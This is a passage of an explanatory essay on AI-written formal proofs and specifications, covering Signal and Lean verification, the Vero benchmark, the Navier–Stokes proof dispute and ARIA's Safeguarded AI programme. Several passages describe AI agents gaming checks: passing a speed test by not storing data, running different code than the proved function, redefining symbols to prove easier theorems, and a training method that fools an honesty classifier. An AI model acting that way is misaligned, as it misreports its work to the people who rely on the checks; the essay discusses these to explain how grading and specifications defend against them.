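| Left out | Threads, dynamic linking, hardware faults | Key generation and other parts of Signal's library |

For Signal, the trusted specifications and the processor model come to about 26,000 lines, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. At one line a minute, a person would still need about eleven working weeks to read them. The agents also flagged roughly 1% of the code for closer human review.

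The no-crash property takes a minute to understand and is the same for every library. People can also reuse the RISC-V model once they have checked it. The test program differs between libraries, and someone should read each one because the proof doesn't cover functions that the test program never calls.

Google DeepMind's team also checked whether its specification would catch real mistakes. It put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and machine-checked proofs showed that each version violated a security theorem. This is the same kind of check as reversing the pump setting in the tank. The theorems rule out those two bugs but might not rule out others.

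In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) welcomes work on compiled code but argues that the trusted part is still huge, since someone has to validate the models of the processor and of Linux. He wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved. He says that when verification took years of expert work, readers could assume that a researcher with a reputation to protect had not proved something trivial, but that they can't assume this about a proof an AI system wrote overnight.

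Keles also points out that a bug report is easy for a person to check, whereas a proof is only as good as its definitions, which few people read. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software toolkit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling because proofs have become easier to produce.

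### Can AI build a whole verified program?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind proved properties of existing code. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could write both the code and the proofs for an entire software project. They translated 43 real projects into Lean, including blockchain protocols, distributed systems and data structures. People reviewed the 2,705 specifications, which the agents could not change. One specification for a bank ledger requires every new account to have a balance of zero.

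The best agent proved every specification in 27 of the 43 projects, but none in the hardest ones. In ten projects, no agent proved every specification, even when the researchers supplied working code and asked only for proofs. The agents did worst on requirements that depend on several parts of a program. They tended to try to prove each requirement separately instead of first proving general results that many proofs could share.

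When the agents could write their own code, they sometimes replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. This is legitimate and makes the proof easier. But the original programmer may have chosen the complicated algorithm for its speed, and a slower replacement would still meet a specification that doesn't mention speed.

The benchmark also lets agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet or that the supplied code is wrong. During development, these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. An owner could give an AI proposer the same option, so that it can prove that requirements contradict each other instead of repeatedly failing to meet them.

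Ye and colleagues' grader blocks edits to the specification and rejects added assumptions. It also looks for separate executable code attached to a definition, which Lean allows, because an agent could use it to prove its theorems about one function while the computer runs another.

### How mathematicians accepted 17 million lines

Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about eight years to read at five seconds per line, eight hours a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

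They could do this because Lean's kernel, a small trusted program like the one in Necula's scheme, checks the proof. Someone who wants to rely on the theorem needs to examine only the statement, the assumptions behind the proof, and the kernel.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line. For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The only difficult part is the zeta function, ζ. When the real part of s is greater than 1, it is the sum

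ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This function has at most one differentiable extension to the rest of the complex plane, excluding s = 1, by a theorem of complex analysis. A sceptic can therefore test any definition of ζ by checking that it agrees with the sum and is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained a definition, proofs that it passes both checks, and a formal statement of the hypothesis. Other people had written these without knowing what Claude's proof would look like, and mathematicians had agreed on the meaning of the hypothesis for more than a century.

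Anthropic also describes how another large proof was checked. In 11 days, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so the mathematics was largely known, but the Lean version ran to 13 million lines. Lean checked the proof and listed the axioms it used, which were only the system's three standard ones. The list would have revealed any step skipped with the word "sorry", which Lean allows. A separate comparator program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched Mathlib's own. Without that comparison, a submission could redefine a symbol and prove an easier theorem that looks the same.

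The kernel could still have a bug, and Keles notes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind. As with Philipp's paired checkers, mathematicians can run the proof through a second kernel, and a disagreement would expose a bug that one kernel alone would miss (Lean, 2026).

A shorter proof can also help people understand a result. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed both the original proof and a later, shorter version of 76,000 lines. The shorter version is no more certain logically, but a team of mathematicians could realistically study it and learn why the theorem is true.

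### When the prose and the proof differ

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI released a Lean proof along with its paper. The theorem is therefore checked. The following month, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raised the separate question of whether the argument in OpenAI's paper is also correct.

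The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this and asked for a Lean version. The false proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The Lean proof was valid, but the argument the model had been asked to translate was still wrong.

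They then found mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in OpenAI's paper concerns a smooth periodic function F of two variables and an operation that undoes differentiation in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the operation's output using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The corresponding Lean result needs the first m + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up the waves that make up F. For a wave of frequency k, undoing the differentiation can magnify it by about |k|, and taking m derivatives magnifies it by |k|^m. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4), so each term in the sum is at most about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum of 1/|k|^p over all nonzero frequencies is finite for any p above 2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a sum with p = 4, so it needs a fifth.

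For a smooth function, which has derivatives of every order, the weaker bound is often just as useful, and the Lean proof uses it to reach the final theorem. In another step, involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check doesn't show that OpenAI's written proof is right, though they don't claim it is wrong. They say the written proof therefore needs the same peer review as any other paper.

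This matters to anyone who wants to reuse part of the argument. A mathematician who cites the lemma with four derivatives is relying on something the Lean code doesn't prove. Similarly, an AI system's explanation of a controller may be wrong even if the checker has verified the controller, and an engineer who relies on that explanation to modify the design could break it. Verifying the modified design would catch the mistake, but only if the specification covers it.

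Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose, including resolving its ambiguities, is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about all possible texts. For a particular paper, a reader can often ask the author what a passage means, or compare the prose with the code lemma by lemma, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

There was also a dispute over whether the theorem was the right one to prove, which could not have arisen with the Riemann hypothesis. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the proof seems eligible for a million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. The official description of the prize problem accepts a proof of any one of four statements, so mathematicians can agree that OpenAI proved its theorem but disagree about whether it answers the question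 they cared about.

### Which research results can a specification cover?

Mathematics is the easiest kind of research to accept this way, because the theorem is the result. Many algorithms are almost as easy. If an AI system proposes a faster way to sort a list, a specification can require the output to be in order and contain the same items as the input, and can also limit the number of steps. Sometimes the algorithm needs no proof, because each output can be checked directly. If a program factorises large numbers, anyone can check its answers by multiplying the factors, even without understanding how the program works.

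Engineering designs are harder because engineers usually judge them in simulation first. An AI system might search for a wing shape with low drag, and a checker could confirm that the simulated drag is below a limit. But the search also favours designs whose drag the simulator underestimates. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2%. On average, the simulator will underestimate the drag of the top-scoring design by about 6.5%. A more powerful search makes this worse because it tries more designs. Engineers can catch the error by measuring the chosen design in a wind tunnel, whose errors are independent of the simulator's.

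Software that has to be fast raises a similar problem. Suppose a coding agent speeds up a database by no longer storing data. If the acceptance test only counts how many records the database confirms each second, the agent's version would score very well. The owner might then add a test that reads each record back. The agent could pass it by keeping the records in memory, which is still much faster than writing them to disk, but a power cut would erase them.

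For a record that nobody later changes or deletes, the missing requirement is

G (confirmed → G (running → readable)),

which means that once the database has confirmed a record, the record is readable whenever the database is running. Even this formula isn't enough by itself. If the model of the computer contains no power cuts, the memory-only database satisfies it. With power cuts in the model, a checker would quickly find the counterexample: the database confirms a record, loses power, restarts and can't find it. The owner therefore has to model the events that would reveal the loss, as well as write the requirement.

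Empirical findings, such as the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure, can't be proved from a specification, because their truth depends on what happens in the world. But researchers can specify part of the acceptance procedure by fixing the analysis before they see the data, and a program can then check that this analysis produces the reported numbers. This matters more with an AI proposer, which can try many analyses quickly. If a drug has no effect and each of 20 independent analyses has a 5% chance of suggesting one, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Testing the chosen analysis once, on data the AI system has never seen, removes this problem. A program can't determine from the data file whether the blood-pressure monitors worked or the patients took their pills, so other researchers still have to repeat important experiments.

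Safety research on AI itself is the hardest case, because the property that researchers want often has no agreed definition. A first attempt at specifying honesty, for example, might be G (asserts p → believes p), meaning that a model never asserts something it doesn't believe. A program can record, more or less, what the model asserts. But "believes" would have to refer to something in the network's billions of numbers, and researchers don't agree on what that is.

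They could substitute something measurable, such as the output of a small classifier trained to detect false statements from the network's internal activity. A proof would then be about the classifier. If an AI system also designed the training method that made the model pass, that method might satisfy the classifier without making the model more honest, much as the coding agent satisfied the speed test. Automated safety research therefore can't rely on proof for its central claims until someone finds definitions that can't be gamed in this way.

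Some safety properties are much easier to define. For example, "This agent can't send data except through an approved gateway" refers to network traffic, which a program can observe. Engineers could try to prove this property about the software that contains the agent, and the proof would hold whether or not the agent was honest. Keles finds a similar range of difficulty within a single product, since people can say precisely what a database should do, but no formula describes a good user interface.

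### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made one of the largest public investments in this approach. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme with a shared language and platform for writing formal models of the world, recording specifications and checking proof certificates. The programme also funds six teams to study how specifications can reflect society's values. It and the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal grew out of the same thinking, and David Dalrymple led both.

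The original plan also included a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that would write the models and proofs. ARIA cancelled that phase in November 2025, close to the application deadline. Judging from the trend across the last four or five leading AI models, the programme's leaders expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway, and they thought it more likely than not that they would select no team (ARIA, 2025). Their forecast about AI abilities has largely held for software and mathematics. Within about a year, commercial laboratories had produced the proofs about Signal, the 123 libraries and the Riemann hypothesis.

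ARIA moved its effort towards the platform. Nora Ammann then took over from Dalrymple, and ARIA announced a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, says the 2024 version aimed to show that advanced AI could deliver economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields. The new starting points are narrower but sensible. People design chips and programs to a precise description, so much of the model already exists. A power grid or a hospital has to be modelled from measurements, and better proof-writing does little to make those measurements more complete.

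ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now lists eight further projects, funded with a total of £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA describes what success "could bring", so the projects show where it thinks proof will be useful, but not yet what proof can do there.
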